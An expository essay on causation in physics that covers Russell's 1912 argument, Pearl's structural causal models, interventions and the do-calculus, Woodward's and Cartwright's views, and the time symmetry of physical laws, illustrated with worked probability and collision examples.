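# Pearl's interventional account of causation and the missing direction of cause in the laws of physics

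## Russell's puzzle about causes and physical equations

Causation is the relation between causes and their effects, and it has a direction, which an equation can easily leave out. Take a barometer and a storm. When the air pressure over a region falls far enough, the barometer reading drops, and shortly afterwards a storm arrives. Suppose this never fails. Write b = 1 for a day on which the reading drops and b = 0 for a day on which it doesn't, and let s be 1 or 0 according to whether a storm follows. Then s = b, every day. Someone who wanted to prevent a storm might look at this equation and decide to hold the barometer's needle up with a finger. That won't work, but nothing in "s = b" rules it out. The equation would hold just as well if needles governed the weather, or if storms governed needles. In fact the air pressure governs both. (This version of the example comes from Richard Jeffrey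 in 1969, by way of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation*.)

Many philosophers have argued that the equations of physics, like s = b, don't show which quantity causes which. Bertrand Russell (1913), in *On the Notion of Cause*, concluded that physics contains no causes and that philosophers should stop using the word. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2009), in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, accepts much of this argument but keeps causes, which he defines by what changes when someone intervenes to alter one part of a system. If the direction of causation isn't in the equations, it has to come from somewhere else, and there is still no agreement on where.

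### Variables, laws and probabilities

A variable is any property that can take more than one value. In *Causal Inference in Statistics*, Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) suggest thinking of a variable as a question and its value as the answer, such as "How old is this person?" and "38." They call any assignment of values to variables an event, so a person's being 38 counts as an event even though nothing happens. An equation states that two quantities are equal, and equality is symmetric.

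Laws of nature are general regularities, such as Newton's law of gravitation, that hold across many times and places. The most relevant here are dynamical laws, which relate a system's state at one time to its states at other times. The state at an instant consists of the quantities used as input to the laws. For the planets, these are their positions and velocities, with their masses treated as constants.

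A system is deterministic, on Russell's definition, when its state E at any time t is a function of certain facts e₁, …, eₙ about it at times t₁, …, tₙ:

E_t = f(e₁, t₁, e₂, t₂, …, eₙ, tₙ, t)

The times t₁ to tₙ need not come before t. Russell also saw that the definition is too easy to satisfy. However erratically a particle moves, some function, perhaps infinitely complicated, gives its position at each moment, so every possible universe would count as deterministic. He therefore required formulas that don't include the date, such as a law of mechanics that gives the accelerations of bodies from their arrangement alone. He wasn't sure that this completely solved the problem.

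A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in Physics* gives the example of two billiard balls that collide on a frictionless table without losing energy. If they had come in differently, they would have gone out differently, and if they had gone out differently, they would have to have come in differently. Newton's laws support both counterfactuals, although only the forward-looking one sounds like a claim about causes.

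Probability does not supply a causal direction either. Suppose that over 100 days the barometer drops on 20, storms come on 20, and both happen on 16. The probability of a storm is 0.2, but the conditional probability of a storm given a drop, written P(storm | drop), is 16/20, or 0.8. Two events A and B are statistically independent when learning of one does not change the probability of the other, or equivalently when P(A and B) = P(A)P(B). Drops and storms are far from independent, since P(drop)P(storm) is 0.04 but P(drop and storm) is 0.16. Swapping A and B leaves the formula unchanged, so when two events are dependent, each carries information about the other.

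This matters for decisions. Pearl and colleagues imagine 700 patients, half of whom chose to take a drug. Men who took it recovered more often than men who didn't (93% against 87%), and so did women (73% against 69%), yet drug takers as a whole recovered less often (78% against 83%). This happened because women recovered less often in general and were much more likely to take the drug. A doctor should go by the separate figures and prescribe it. A second example keeps the same numbers but swaps the labels "drug" and "no drug", and divides patients by whether their blood pressure was low or high after treatment. The drug takers now do worse within each group and better overall. Since the drug works partly by lowering blood pressure, splitting patients by blood pressure hides its benefit, and the doctor should go by the overall figures. The decisions rest on different figures because sex influences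 who takes the drug, whereas the drug influences blood pressure, and the table doesn't show the direction of these influences.

### Russell's lecture

Russell read his paper to the Aristotelian Society, as its president, on 4 November 1912, according to Huw Price's centenary lecture *Where would we be without counterfactuals?* Russell complained that philosophers of every school take causation to be an axiom of science, although the word "cause" never occurs in an advanced science like gravitational astronomy. He argued that physics had stopped looking for causes because there are none, and that the "law of causality" survives, like the monarchy, "only because it is erroneously supposed to do no harm."

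The absence of the word "cause" from physics proves little by itself. Jovanović and Lazarević (2025) observe in *How Causal Realism Survived Russell's Attack* that causation might not be among the basic concepts of physics and still be definable in terms of them. The more serious part of Russell's argument is his account of what physics has instead of causes. He wrote that among bodies that attract one another, nothing can be called a cause or an effect, and "there is merely a formula."

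Newton's law of gravitation gives the acceleration of each body from the positions of all the others. From the positions and velocities at noon today, astronomers can work out the accelerations, use them to find the positions and velocities a moment later, and repeat. The same procedure works backward with a negative time step, so they can calculate ancient eclipses as well as future ones. Russell added that the positions at two instants would do in place of positions and velocities at one. Either set of data determines the arrangement of the system at every other time, earlier or later.

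Russell's most famous claim about time is therefore that the future "determines" the past "in exactly the same sense" as the past determines the future. In his sense, some variables determine another when the other is a function of them, which involves no pushing or compelling. The claim is about two-way determination, in which the state at one time fixes both earlier and later states. Philosophers often read Russell as relying on time-reversal invariance, roughly the idea that a film of any lawful process would also show a lawful process when run backwards. That is a separate property, and the passage about determination does not depend on it.

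Arsenic seems to determine death in a way that death does not determine arsenic, since people die of many things. Russell called this asymmetry illusory and thought it came from how we describe the two events. "A man's death" is vague and narrow, so many different pasts lead to it. If we instead describe the effect as the whole state of the world five minutes later, and the cause merely as somebody's drinking a dose of arsenic, then one cause has many possible effects. This seems right for determination in Russell's functional sense. Even so, giving people arsenic is a way of killing them, while killing them is not a way of getting arsenic into them beforehand. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright made a related reply in 1979, arguing that we need causal notions to tell effective strategies from ineffective ones.

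Russell discussed action in answering the objection that our wishes can change the future but not the past. He called this a tautology, because an effect is by definition later than its cause. He added that our present wishes depend on the past, so if they had been different, the past would have been different too. He thought the difference we feel comes mainly from memory, because we can remember the past but not the future, and it is pointless to wish for a different outcome when we already know what happened. He thought it equally pointless to wish away an eclipse that astronomers have predicted.

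### "Same cause, same effect"

Russell also makes an objection that has little to do with symmetry. Philosophers supposed that science rests on the principle "same cause, same effect". That principle is informative only if the cause is the kind of event that can happen again, like putting a penny in a slot machine. But between any two instants there is always a third, so some interval must separate cause from effect, and something can go wrong in that interval. In Russell's example, an earthquake upsets the machine before the ticket comes out, so the penny alone is not enough to produce the ticket.

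The principle is false if we describe the cause loosely, but we can repair it by including more conditions in the cause, such as a working mechanism and the absence of an earthquake. How much we must include depends on the physics. In Newtonian theories, where influences may travel at any speed, the cause must include the state of the entire universe at some earlier time, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Under relativity, it must include the state of a complete cross-section of the region from which a signal no faster than light could arrive. The principle is true of causes described this fully, but states so large and detailed will practically never occur twice, so it has almost no repeated cases to apply to.

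Jovanović and Lazarević consider this the stronger of Russell's two main arguments. It seriously damages the view that causation consists in exceptionless regularity between kinds of events, but does much less damage to the view that a cause makes a difference to its effect. Striking a match can make a difference to whether it lights even though damp matches don't light. Russell himself accepted modest, everyday causal claims like this. He granted that stones break windows fairly reliably, and he described "A causes B" as the simplest case of a practically isolated system, one that the rest of the universe does not in fact disturb beyond some margin of error. He regarded such isolation as good fortune and gave it no place in a finished science.

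### Russell's change of mind

Russell later moved away from this view. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), he wrote that "all science rests upon induction and causality". Frisch (2020) quotes this remark in *Notes to Causation in Physics* because people so often forget it. In *Cause in the Later Russell*, Elizabeth Eames traces the shift through several of his books. In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), a cause was still only a "nearly invariable antecedent". *Human Knowledge* (1948) has five postulates that Russell thought necessary for any inference beyond what we observe, and all five involve causality.

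Looking back in *Non-Demonstrative Inference*, Russell picked out the postulate of separable causal lines as perhaps the most important. A causal line is a series of events, such as a light or sound wave, in which some events let us infer something about the others, whatever is happening elsewhere. This postulate goes against the earthquake argument. Russell now said that everything may affect everything else, but that science could never have begun if we could not make rough predictions from partial knowledge. He therefore treated the isolation he had put down to luck in 1912 as something science has to assume.

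Eames doubts that Russell ever justified this stronger notion of cause. His theory requires physical causes to be followed by perceptions, but we can never observe that sequence because we observe only our own perceptions. Russell also restored causes to science without explaining why they run in one direction. As he defined it, a causal line allows inference from later events to earlier ones as readily as the reverse.

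Russell later gave up his early view, but a milder form of it survives. PhilPapers' *Causal Eliminativism* uses the label "neo-Russellians" for those who agree that fundamental physics contains no causal facts but treat causation as a higher-level phenomenon, whereas Russell had wanted to drop the notion altogether.

### Pearl's version

Pearl presented the puzzle to a general audience in a 1996 lecture at UCLA, which he later printed in his book *Causality*. His example is Newton's f = ma, where f is the force on a body, m its mass and a its acceleration. We can also write this as a = f/m or m = f/a. The three forms are equivalent, and any two of the quantities fix the third. Yet we say that force causes acceleration, not that acceleration causes force. The ratio f/a helps us work out the mass but doesn't cause it.

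Physicists seem untroubled by Russell's puzzle. Pearl quotes the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who noted against Russell that hardly an issue of *Physical Review* lacks an article with "cause" or "causality" in its title. Pearl says that physicists "write equations in the office and talk cause–effect in the cafeteria". He thinks Russell would have had a good argument against treating this talk as shorthand for the equations, as "multiply by 5" is shorthand for repeated addition. Russell could have replied that causal statements cannot abbreviate the equations because they run in only one direction, while the equations run in both.

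People manage with this double language because they already know which way causes run. A computer does not. Tell it that if the grass is wet, then it rained, and that if we break this bottle, the grass will get wet. It will conclude that if we break this bottle, then it rained. Each premise is acceptable in ordinary speech, but one is an inference from an effect back to its likely cause and the other is a prediction about an action, and plain "if … then" does not distinguish them. Pearl returned to the barometer when he spoke to a reporter for Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018). Algebra, he complained, has no way to express that the coming storm makes the barometer fall and not the reverse. (Strictly, falling pressure is behind both, but the complaint survives the correction.)

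In *Judea Pearl on Cause and Effect*, a conversation with the physicist Sean Carroll, Pearl said that physics has no cause and effect because its equations are symmetrical in time and because the equals sign is symmetrical. These are different facts. Rearranging f = ma has nothing to do with time, since the force and the acceleration occur at the same instant. The equation for the spread of heat distinguishes past from future, but its equals sign is still symmetrical.

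### Two questions

Price (1993), in *The Direction of Causation*, starts from a similar distinction. Causation is asymmetric, so if A is a cause of B, then B is not a cause of A. Effects also never, or almost never, come before their causes. A theory of causation therefore has to explain both what distinguishes a cause from its effect and why the direction from cause to effect matches the direction from past to future so closely. Price and Weslake, in *The Time-Asymmetry of Causation*, call this match the puzzle of the time-asymmetry of causation.

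Defining the cause as the earlier event does not explain how causes differ from effects or why causes come first. Russell more or less adopted this definition when he called it a tautology that we cannot affect the past. But the barometer drops before the storm and the rooster crows before sunrise, and neither causes what follows. The definition also does not fit f = ma, where we distinguish cause from effect although neither comes first. A theory might conceivably explain why force causes acceleration and still not explain why causes precede effects when time passes between them. Calling the later event the effect does not explain why people can do something today about tomorrow's flood but nothing about yesterday's.

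## Structural causal models and interventions

Engineers seem to have no trouble working with the direction of influence every day. A circuit diagram shows which component feeds which, so an engineer can read off the output for any input. She can also predict what will happen if she cuts a wire, ties two signals together or swaps one kind of gate for another, even if the designer never considered such changes. Pearl builds his account of causation on this ability to predict the effects of changes. He argues that the ability depends on each gate being a separate mechanism, which an engineer can change without changing the others. Early economists called this property autonomy, and philosophers usually call it modularity.

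### Pearl's circuit

His smallest example has two components. A multiplier takes an input X and doubles it to give Y, and an adder takes Y and adds 1 to give Z:

Y = 2X
Z = Y + 1

Suppose the engineer disconnects Y from the multiplier and holds it at 0. Y no longer depends on X, so she replaces Y = 2X with Y = 0. The adder still works, so Z = 0 + 1 = 1. X keeps its input value. Pearl calls this replacement of an equation "surgery".

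Now solve the original equations for X and Y instead:

X = Y/2
Y = Z − 1

Both pairs of equations have the same solutions, such as X = 3, Y = 6 and Z = 7. But read as a wiring diagram, the new pair describes a different machine. Z is now the input, one component subtracts 1 from it to give Y, and another halves Y to give X. To hold Y at 0, the engineer has to replace Y = Z − 1 with Y = 0. The halving component then gives X = 0, and Z can be anything.

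So the two machines behave identically until someone intervenes on Y, which changes Z in the original machine and X in the rewritten one. A little more algebra removes the causal structure altogether. The equations Z = 2X + 1 and Y + Z = 4X + 1 again have the same solutions, but neither is "the equation for Y", so an engineer who had only these two would not know which to cross out. Algebra preserves the solutions of a set of equations but not the pairing of each equation with one variable and one mechanism, which surgery depends on.

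Pearl therefore defines Y as a cause of Z if, when we replace the equation for Y with a constant, the solution for Z depends on which constant we chose. In the original circuit, Y causes Z but not X. The definition distinguishes a cause from its effect without mentioning time, and it gives no reason why causes should come first.

### The parts of a model

Pearl (2009), in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, puts the idea into general form. A structural causal model has two kinds of variable. The exogenous variables, U, get their values from outside the model, and the model's equations determine the endogenous variables, V. Each endogenous variable Xᵢ has its own equation:

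xᵢ = fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ)

Here paᵢ stands for the values of the "parents" of Xᵢ, the other endogenous variables that directly determine it. The term uᵢ, which Pearl calls an error or disturbance, covers everything else that affects Xᵢ. Each equation has to represent a separate mechanism. The model also includes a probability distribution P(u) over the exogenous variables.

The equals sign in a structural equation is a little misleading. Pearl (2019), in *Probabilistic Reasoning*, compares it to the assignment operator := in programming languages, which works out the right-hand side and stores the result in the variable on the left. Moving a term from one side to the other changes the meaning of a structural equation, though not of an ordinary one.

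The model's graph has an arrow to each variable from each of its parents. The circuit's graph is X → Y → Z. If no path of arrows leads back to where it started, the graph is acyclic, and any choice of values for U fixes the value of every variable in V. The distribution over U then fixes a distribution over V. All the randomness therefore comes from U, and the mechanisms are deterministic. Pearl knows that quantum mechanics suggests chance is part of the laws, but he prefers deterministic mechanisms because they fit people's intuitions better and because he needs them to define some counterfactuals.

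Graphs with loops are possible too. Pearl gives a standard model from economics:

q = b₁p + d₁i + u₁
p = b₂q + d₂w + u₂

Consumers choose the quantity q to buy based on the price p and their income i. Producers set the price based on demand and the wage rate w. The model describes a long-run equilibrium, in which today's price responds to yesterday's demand. If the government fixes the price at p₀, then p = p₀ replaces the producers' equation and the consumers' equation stays the same, so q = b₁p₀ + d₁i + u₁. Some economists write the model with q on the left of both equations. Pearl points out that they then can't analyse price controls without some further device, because the equations don't show which one the government's decision replaces.

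### The causal Markov condition

Low barometer readings and storms go together because air pressure influences both. But the reading gives no further information about the storm to someone who already knows the air pressure, so air pressure "screens off" the reading from the storm.

The causal Markov condition generalises this. It states that every variable is independent of its nondescendants, given its parents. (The descendants of a variable are those we can reach from it by following the arrows forward.) When the condition holds, the probability of any combination of values is a product with one factor for each variable:

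P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | pa₁) × … × P(xₙ | paₙ)

For the barometer this gives P(pressure) × P(reading | pressure) × P(storm | pressure).

The condition holds in every model that has an acyclic graph and mutually independent disturbances. Once we know the values of a variable's parents, only its own disturbance uᵢ can still affect it. Its nondescendants provide no further information about the variable, because they depend only on other disturbances, which are independent of uᵢ.

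The most substantive assumption is that the exogenous variables are independent, which Pearl derives from two claims about causes. The first is that the modeller must include every variable that causes two or more of the others. The second, which Pearl takes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is that if two variables are dependent, either one causes the other or a third causes both. If we leave air pressure out of the barometer model, the disturbances to the reading and the storm become correlated and the Markov condition fails. This leaves open what in the physical world might make separate inputs independent.

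Authors also differ over whether the definition of a structural causal model requires independent disturbances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causation in physics includes this requirement. Pearl's chapter allows dependent disturbances and reserves the name "Markovian" for acyclic models whose disturbances are independent.

Patterns of independence reveal the direction of some arrows. Suppose a sprinkler runs on a timer regardless of the weather, so the graph is rain → wet grass ← sprinkler. Rain and the sprinkler are independent, but they become dependent once we learn that the grass is wet, because ruling out one explanation makes the other more likely. In a chain like X → Y → Z, or where one cause has two effects, the outer variables are instead dependent until we learn the value of the middle one. Two acyclic graphs can represent exactly the same distributions if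 and only if they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same "collisions", meaning places where arrows from two unconnected variables meet.

A single arrow between two variables involves no collision, so probabilities alone can't determine its direction. In Pearl's example, any joint distribution that fits fire → smoke also fits smoke → fire. He suggests choosing between them by asking which variable responds to the other. Putting out the fire stops the smoke, but clearing the smoke doesn't put out the fire. This is a sensible way to draw an arrow, but it relies on causal knowledge the modeller already has.

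The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, written by the philosopher James Woodward, has a less obvious case. Start with

Y = aX + U
Z = bX + cY + V

where U and V are disturbances, and substitute the equation for Y into the equation for Z. This gives Z = dX + W, with d = b + ac and W = cU + V. With a = 2, b = 1 and c = 3, for example, Z = X + 3Y + V becomes Z = 7X + W. Both versions fit every correlation among X, Y and Z. But if an experimenter raises Y by 1 and leaves X alone, Z rises by 3 according to the original version and does not change according to the rewritten one. For Woodward, the version that gets such experiments right is the one that represents the causes correctly.

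However, the disturbances in the rewritten version are correlated even if U and V are not, because W contains U. Someone who insisted on independent disturbances would reject that version without doing the experiment. The independence assumption can therefore sometimes help identify the causal model, though it does not help with fire and smoke.

### Seeing and doing

Pearl writes do(X = x) for an intervention that sets X to the value x. The intervention produces a new model by replacing the equation for X with X = x and leaving the other equations and the distribution P(u) unchanged. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y in this new model, whereas P(y | x) is the probability of y in the original model among the cases where X happened to be x.

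Suppose it rains on 30% of days, and the grass is wet on 90% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. Rain influences the grass, and nothing influences both. Then

P(wet) = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41
P(rain | wet) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 0.66

Wet grass is good evidence of rain. But if we wet the grass with a hose, we replace the equation for wetness and leave the equation for rain alone, so P(rain | do(wet)) is still 0.3. Intervening on rain does change the probability of wet grass, which would be 0.9 if we made it rain and 0.2 if we prevented rain.

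Now reverse the arrow, so that wetness causes rain. Let the grass be wet on 41% of days, and let the probability of rain be about 0.66 when it is wet and 0.05 when it is dry. This model gives the same probability as before to each of the four combinations of rain or no rain with wet or dry grass. A lifetime of watching the lawn could not distinguish the two models, but they give different predictions for interventions:

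| Probability | Rain causes wetness | Wetness causes rain |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, when we see wet grass | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Rain, when we wet the grass | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Wet grass, when we see rain | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Wet grass, when we make it rain | 0.90 | 0.41 |

Anyone could test which is right by wetting the grass with a hose over a few weeks. The same distinction corrects the computer's mistake about the broken bottle, because we can't infer rain from wet grass when we know that we wet the grass ourselves.

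For models that satisfy the Markov condition, there is a general formula for the distribution after an intervention:

P(v | do(x)) = the product of P(vᵢ | paᵢ) over every variable Vᵢ that we did not set

This formula applies to every combination of values v in which X = x, and all other combinations have probability 0. It is the earlier product without the factors for the variables we set. If we force the barometer's needle down, we remove the factor P(reading | pressure) and keep P(pressure) and P(storm | pressure). With the figures from the 100 days of weather, the probability of a storm stays at 0.2, although it is 0.8 on days when the needle drops by itself.

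A useful consequence is what Pearl calls the adjustment formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, pa) P(pa)

The sum runs over the possible values of the parents of X. For each value, the formula takes the frequency of y among cases with x. It then averages these frequencies, weighted by how common each value of the parents is in the whole population.

This formula explains the advice about the 700 patients who chose whether to take a drug. The calculation assumes that sex was the only thing that influenced both their choice and their recovery. The recovery rates imply that men made up about a quarter of the patients who took the drug and more than three quarters of those who didn't, or about half of the whole group. If everyone took the drug, about 0.5 × 93% + 0.5 × 73% = 83% would recover. If nobody did, about 0.5 × 87% + 0.5 × 69% = 78% would. The raw rates were the reverse, 78% with the drug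 and 83% without it. In the second version of the example, blood pressure is not a parent of the drug variable, so the formula requires no adjustment for it.

### The do-calculus

The adjustment formula requires data on the parents of X, which are often unobserved. Pearl's do-calculus is a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that mix actions with observations. Researchers use the rules to try to reach an expression without the do-operator, which they can then estimate without an experiment. The graph determines whether each rule applies.

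The chain rain → wet → slippery illustrates the three rules. Rule 1 lets us ignore an irrelevant observation. If we wet the pavement ourselves, learning whether it rained doesn't change the probability that the pavement is slippery, so P(slippery | do(wet), rain) = P(slippery | do(wet)). Rule 2 lets us replace an action with an observation of the same fact. Since nothing influences both rain and wetness, P(wet | do(rain)) = P(wet | rain). Rule 3 lets us ignore an irrelevant action. Wetting the pavement doesn't affect whether it rains, so P(rain | do(wet)) = P(rain).

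In his lecture, Pearl applies the calculus to the dispute over whether smoking causes lung cancer. The tobacco industry, with support from the statistician Ronald Fisher, suggested that an unknown gene might cause both lung cancer and a craving for nicotine. If the gene alone explained the correlation between smoking and cancer, then P(cancer | do(smoke)) = P(cancer), and banning cigarettes would not prevent any lung cancer. If both the gene and smoking may play a part, data on smoking and cancer alone can't separate their effects.

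But suppose smoking causes cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs, and the gene has no effect on tar except through smoking. Then measuring the tar is enough:

P(cancer | do(smoke)) = Σₜ P(t | smoke) Σₛ P(cancer | t, s) P(s)

Here t is the amount of tar and s indicates whether a person smokes. The term P(t | smoke) is the effect of smoking on tar, and the gene does not distort this effect. The inner sum is the effect of tar on cancer, adjusted for smoking. The formula can be computed without running an experiment or finding the gene.

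The three rules are also complete, which means that if they can't remove the do-operator from an expression, no other method can without stronger assumptions. But the calculus doesn't produce the graph's arrows, so someone has to supply them. The algebra would work just as well if the arrow between smoking and tar pointed the wrong way.

### What would have happened

Some questions can't be answered from the graph and the probabilities alone, and we need the equations as well. Pearl imagines a large randomised trial in which half of the treated patients die and half of the untreated patients die too. If Joe took the treatment and died, we can't tell from these results whether he would have lived without it.

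Perhaps the treatment does nothing, and half the population would die either way. Or perhaps it kills half the population, who would otherwise live, and saves the other half, who would otherwise die. Both explanations fit the trial perfectly, but Joe would have died anyway under the first and lived under the second.

Given the equations, Pearl answers such questions in three steps. First, he uses what actually happened to work out the values of the exogenous variables. Second, he replaces the equation for the variable imagined to be different. Third, he solves the altered model with the exogenous values from the first step. In the second story, Joe's death under treatment shows that he belonged to the group who die only if treated, so he would have recovered without treatment.

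Pearl shows that this question about patients who died also has consequences for living patients. In this trial, among the patients who died under treatment, the share who would have recovered without it must equal the share of untreated survivors who will die if they are treated now.

Pearl describes the steps as explaining the past, bending the course of history slightly, and predicting the future. The procedure therefore excludes "backtracking" counterfactuals, in which a different effect would have required a different cause. For example, a model of two colliding billiard balls might treat their incoming velocities as exogenous. In that model, it is false that if the balls had gone out differently, they would have come in differently. But this depends on how we set up the model. If we had made the outgoing velocities exogenous instead, the same three steps would make that counterfactual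 true.

### Woodward's definition of an intervention

Pearl's do operator changes a model by crossing out an equation, but experimenters have to act on the world, which can introduce errors that the operator avoids. If an experimenter moves a barometer's needle by hand, but pushes it down only after checking that the air pressure is low, storms will still follow low readings, although the needle has no effect on the weather. Similarly, patients given a useless drug may get better because being treated cheers them up.

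Woodward's definition rules out these cases. In the version he developed with Christopher Hitchcock, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, an event or process I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

1. I is the only cause of X, so that X's usual causes no longer affect it.
2. I does not cause Y by any route that bypasses X.
3. No cause of I affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
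4. I does not change the values of Y's other causes, except those on the path from I through X to Y.

The cheerful patients violate condition 2, and the experimenter who watches the air pressure violates condition 3. Randomised trials are a way to meet condition 3. Patients' incomes and habits normally influence which treatment they get. The experimenter breaks that link by assigning the treatments, and doing so by coin toss ensures the link stays broken, because incomes and habits don't affect the toss.

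On this approach, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. A natural event can count as an intervention even if no human does anything, and scientists call such cases natural experiments.

Woodward and Pearl agree about most ordinary cases, but they define interventions differently. Pearl's intervention on X leaves every other mechanism in the model unchanged, including any by which X affects Y. Woodward defines an intervention for a particular pair of variables, without mentioning the connection between them. For Pearl, the effect of setting X to x is the whole resulting distribution of Y, P(y | do(x)). If Y = aX + U, this includes the contribution of U. Woodward instead measures the effect by comparing the results of setting X to x and to x′, and the difference, a(x − x′), isolates the contribution of X.

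Pearl and Woodward also differ over whether an intervention has to be possible. Formally, Pearl's operator can set any variable to any value. Woodward's definition requires an actual event or process, which raises the question of whether one could occur. The moon's gravity causes the tides, but any process that moved the moon, such as a massive body passing by, might also pull on the oceans directly and so violate condition 2. Woodward answers that the intervention need not be physically possible, as long as a well-supported theory determines what would happen if it occurred, as Newton's theory does for the moon.

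In quantum physics, whether a relation counts as causal can depend on whether interventions must be possible. The spins of two entangled particles are related by law even when the particles are far apart. If we can set one spin on paper and calculate the other, the relation looks causal. But physicists generally think it is impossible to control one particle's spin by acting on the other, so if we count only possible interventions, the relation is not causal. That seems the better result for a theory that connects causes with control.

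Both definitions need refining to handle effects that cancel out. Suppose Z = 2X and Y = 3Z − 6X. Y stays at 0 whatever value we give X, so by the simple test X does not cause Y. But if we hold Z fixed with a separate intervention and then raise X by 1, Y falls by 6. Woodward therefore calls X a direct cause of Y but not a total cause.

### The charge of circularity

To intervene on X is to cause X to change, and each of Woodward's four conditions uses the notion of a cause. Explaining causes in terms of interventions therefore looks like explaining causes in terms of causes. Woodward agrees that the definition is circular in this sense, and says critics have understated the problem, since an intervention must meet several causal conditions, not just one. Strandin observes in *Higher seminar in the philosophy of science* that many who reject the theory consider this circularity its fatal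 flaw.

Woodward's main reply is that the circle doesn't include the relation under investigation. To find out whether the needle causes storms, an experimenter has to know that her coin toss determined the needle's position and that coin tosses don't otherwise affect the weather, but she doesn't have to know the answer already. If she did, she could never learn anything from experiments. This reply works for Woodward's definition but is less convincing for Pearl's, which requires the mechanism from X to Y to stay intact and so mentions the connection in question.

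The theory also has substance, because it conflicts with other theories. If a gardener forgets to water a plant and it dies, her failure to water it caused its death on an interventionist view, since watering it would have kept it alive. Her failure was not a cause according to theories that require a cause to transfer something like energy to its effect, because nothing of that kind passed from the gardener to the plant.

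Strandin proposes reformulating the theory so that nobody can mistake it for an analysis of what "cause" means, while keeping it useful for reasoning about causes. This seems a fair description of what interventions can do. They let us get new causal knowledge only when we already have some. Someone who knew every equation of physics but no causal facts could not tell whether any event met the four conditions. Woodward (2023), in *Notes to Causation and Manipulability*, leaves room for the view that underlying laws and mechanisms give a better account of what some causal claims mean. The original puzzle remains whether those laws and mechanisms could also determine the direction of causation.

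### Mechanisms that can't be changed separately

Surgery gives the right answer only if the system is modular, meaning that changing one mechanism leaves the others as they were. Nancy Cartwright doubts that causal systems are generally modular. In "Modularity: It Can—and Generally Does—Fail", she argues against Pearl, Woodward, the philosopher Daniel Hausman and others that there can be causation without modularity. She also questions whether it is always possible to vary a single cause without changing the overall set of laws.

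Mechanisms often share parts. If a single belt drives both the fan and the water pump in an engine, cutting the belt to stop the fan also stops the pump. A mechanic can stop the fan alone by unbolting it, but in some systems one mechanism can't be changed without changing another. When a government fixes prices, for instance, consumers expect shortages and start hoarding, so the intervention on the producers' equation also changes the consumers' equation.

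Pearl discusses this example himself and responds by extending the model with equations that describe how consumers' behaviour depends on the price policy. This is good advice for an economist but a weaker defence of modularity in general, because it assumes that a finer description with separable mechanisms always exists. And if we may keep adding equations until modularity holds, it is hard to see what could count against it.

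Physics raises a version of the problem because Woodward's condition 1 requires an intervention to take complete control of X, and nobody can free an asteroid's acceleration from the sun's gravity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one possible reply is to use "soft" interventions, which add an influence on X without removing the existing ones. For example, a rocket engine attached to the asteroid changes its acceleration while the sun continues to pull. This adds a term to the equation for X without deleting any. Philosophers still disagree about which kind of intervention gives the better account of causes, but soft interventions at least show that a cause can make a measurable difference without anyone breaking a law of nature.

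Cartwright's dispute with Hausman and Woodward also concerns the Markov condition, which they had argued follows from the connection between causes and manipulation. In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) accepted that her comments exposed gaps in their argument and set out to reconstruct it. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, replied that the proof is invalid. She added that its premise is only that a relation is causal if it passes a certain kind of test, not that we can use causes to manipulate their effects. A relation could be causal and never pass the test, because nothing can vary the cause separately. Successful interventions are excellent evidence of causation, but it doesn't follow that all causation consists in what interventions would do.

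Pearl's example of f = ma shows why interventions require separable mechanisms. If f is the total force on a body, nobody can set the body's acceleration without changing f. Holding the body still, for example, takes another force, which changes the total. We can cross out a = f/m on paper, but no physical intervention corresponds to doing so.

Let f be the pull of one particular spring on a body. If we stretch the spring further, the body accelerates more. If we clamp the body so that it can't accelerate, the spring pulls as hard as before. The pull is therefore a cause of the acceleration, but not the other way around. But to get this result we had to bring in a spring and a clamp, neither of which appears in f = ma.

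## Three ways in which physical laws are symmetric

Anyone can rearrange Pearl's example, f = ma, and time plays no part in it. Physicists even read the equation in different directions for different jobs. In a rotating frame of reference, as De Angelis (2024) notes in *Causality in Physics*, they start from an acceleration and ascribe a centrifugal "force" to it. An equation is algebraically symmetric when we can solve it for any of its terms and every version has the same solutions as the original. (Not every equation goes this far. From y = x² and y = 9, we can't tell whether x is 3 or −3.)

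Two other properties do concern time, and philosophers often call both "time symmetry". Farr and Reutlinger (2013), in *A Relic of a Bygone Age?*, complain that writers on Russell conflate the two.

Russell described the property of two-way determination. A law has this property if, for every state it permits at a given time, it permits exactly one history that passes through that state.

Malament (2003), in *On the time reversal invariance of classical electromagnetic theory*, gives the standard definition of time-reversal invariance. Let S(t) be the state at time t, and let R be an operation that turns each state into its reverse. A theory is time-reversal invariant if, whenever it permits the history S(t), it also permits the history R(S(−t)), in which the reversed states occur in the opposite order.

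### A collision run both ways

Two balls of equal mass move toward each other on a frictionless track. Ball A moves right at 3 m/s and ball B moves left at 1 m/s, so their velocities are 3 and −1. They collide at position 0 and lose no energy. Because the masses are equal, conservation of momentum requires the velocities to add up to 2 after the collision, as they did before, and conservation of energy requires their squares to add up to 10. Only two pairs of velocities meet both conditions. The first is the original pair, with A at 3 and B at −1, which would mean that the balls had passed through each other. The balls must therefore exchange velocities, leaving A with −1 and B with 3.

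Now suppose we know only the outcome, with A at −1 and B at 3. The same two equations give the same two pairs, so we conclude that A came in at 3 and B at −1. This is two-way determination. We can calculate the outcome of a single collision from its start, or its start from its outcome, without reversing the collision itself.

Time-reversal invariance brings in a second collision, the one we would see in a film of the first run backwards:

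| | One second before contact | One second after contact |
|---|---|---|
| Original collision | A at −3 m, velocity 3; B at 1 m, velocity −1 | A at −1 m, velocity −1; B at 3 m, velocity 3 |
| Reversed collision | A at −1 m, velocity 1; B at 3 m, velocity −3 | A at −3 m, velocity −3; B at 1 m, velocity 1 |

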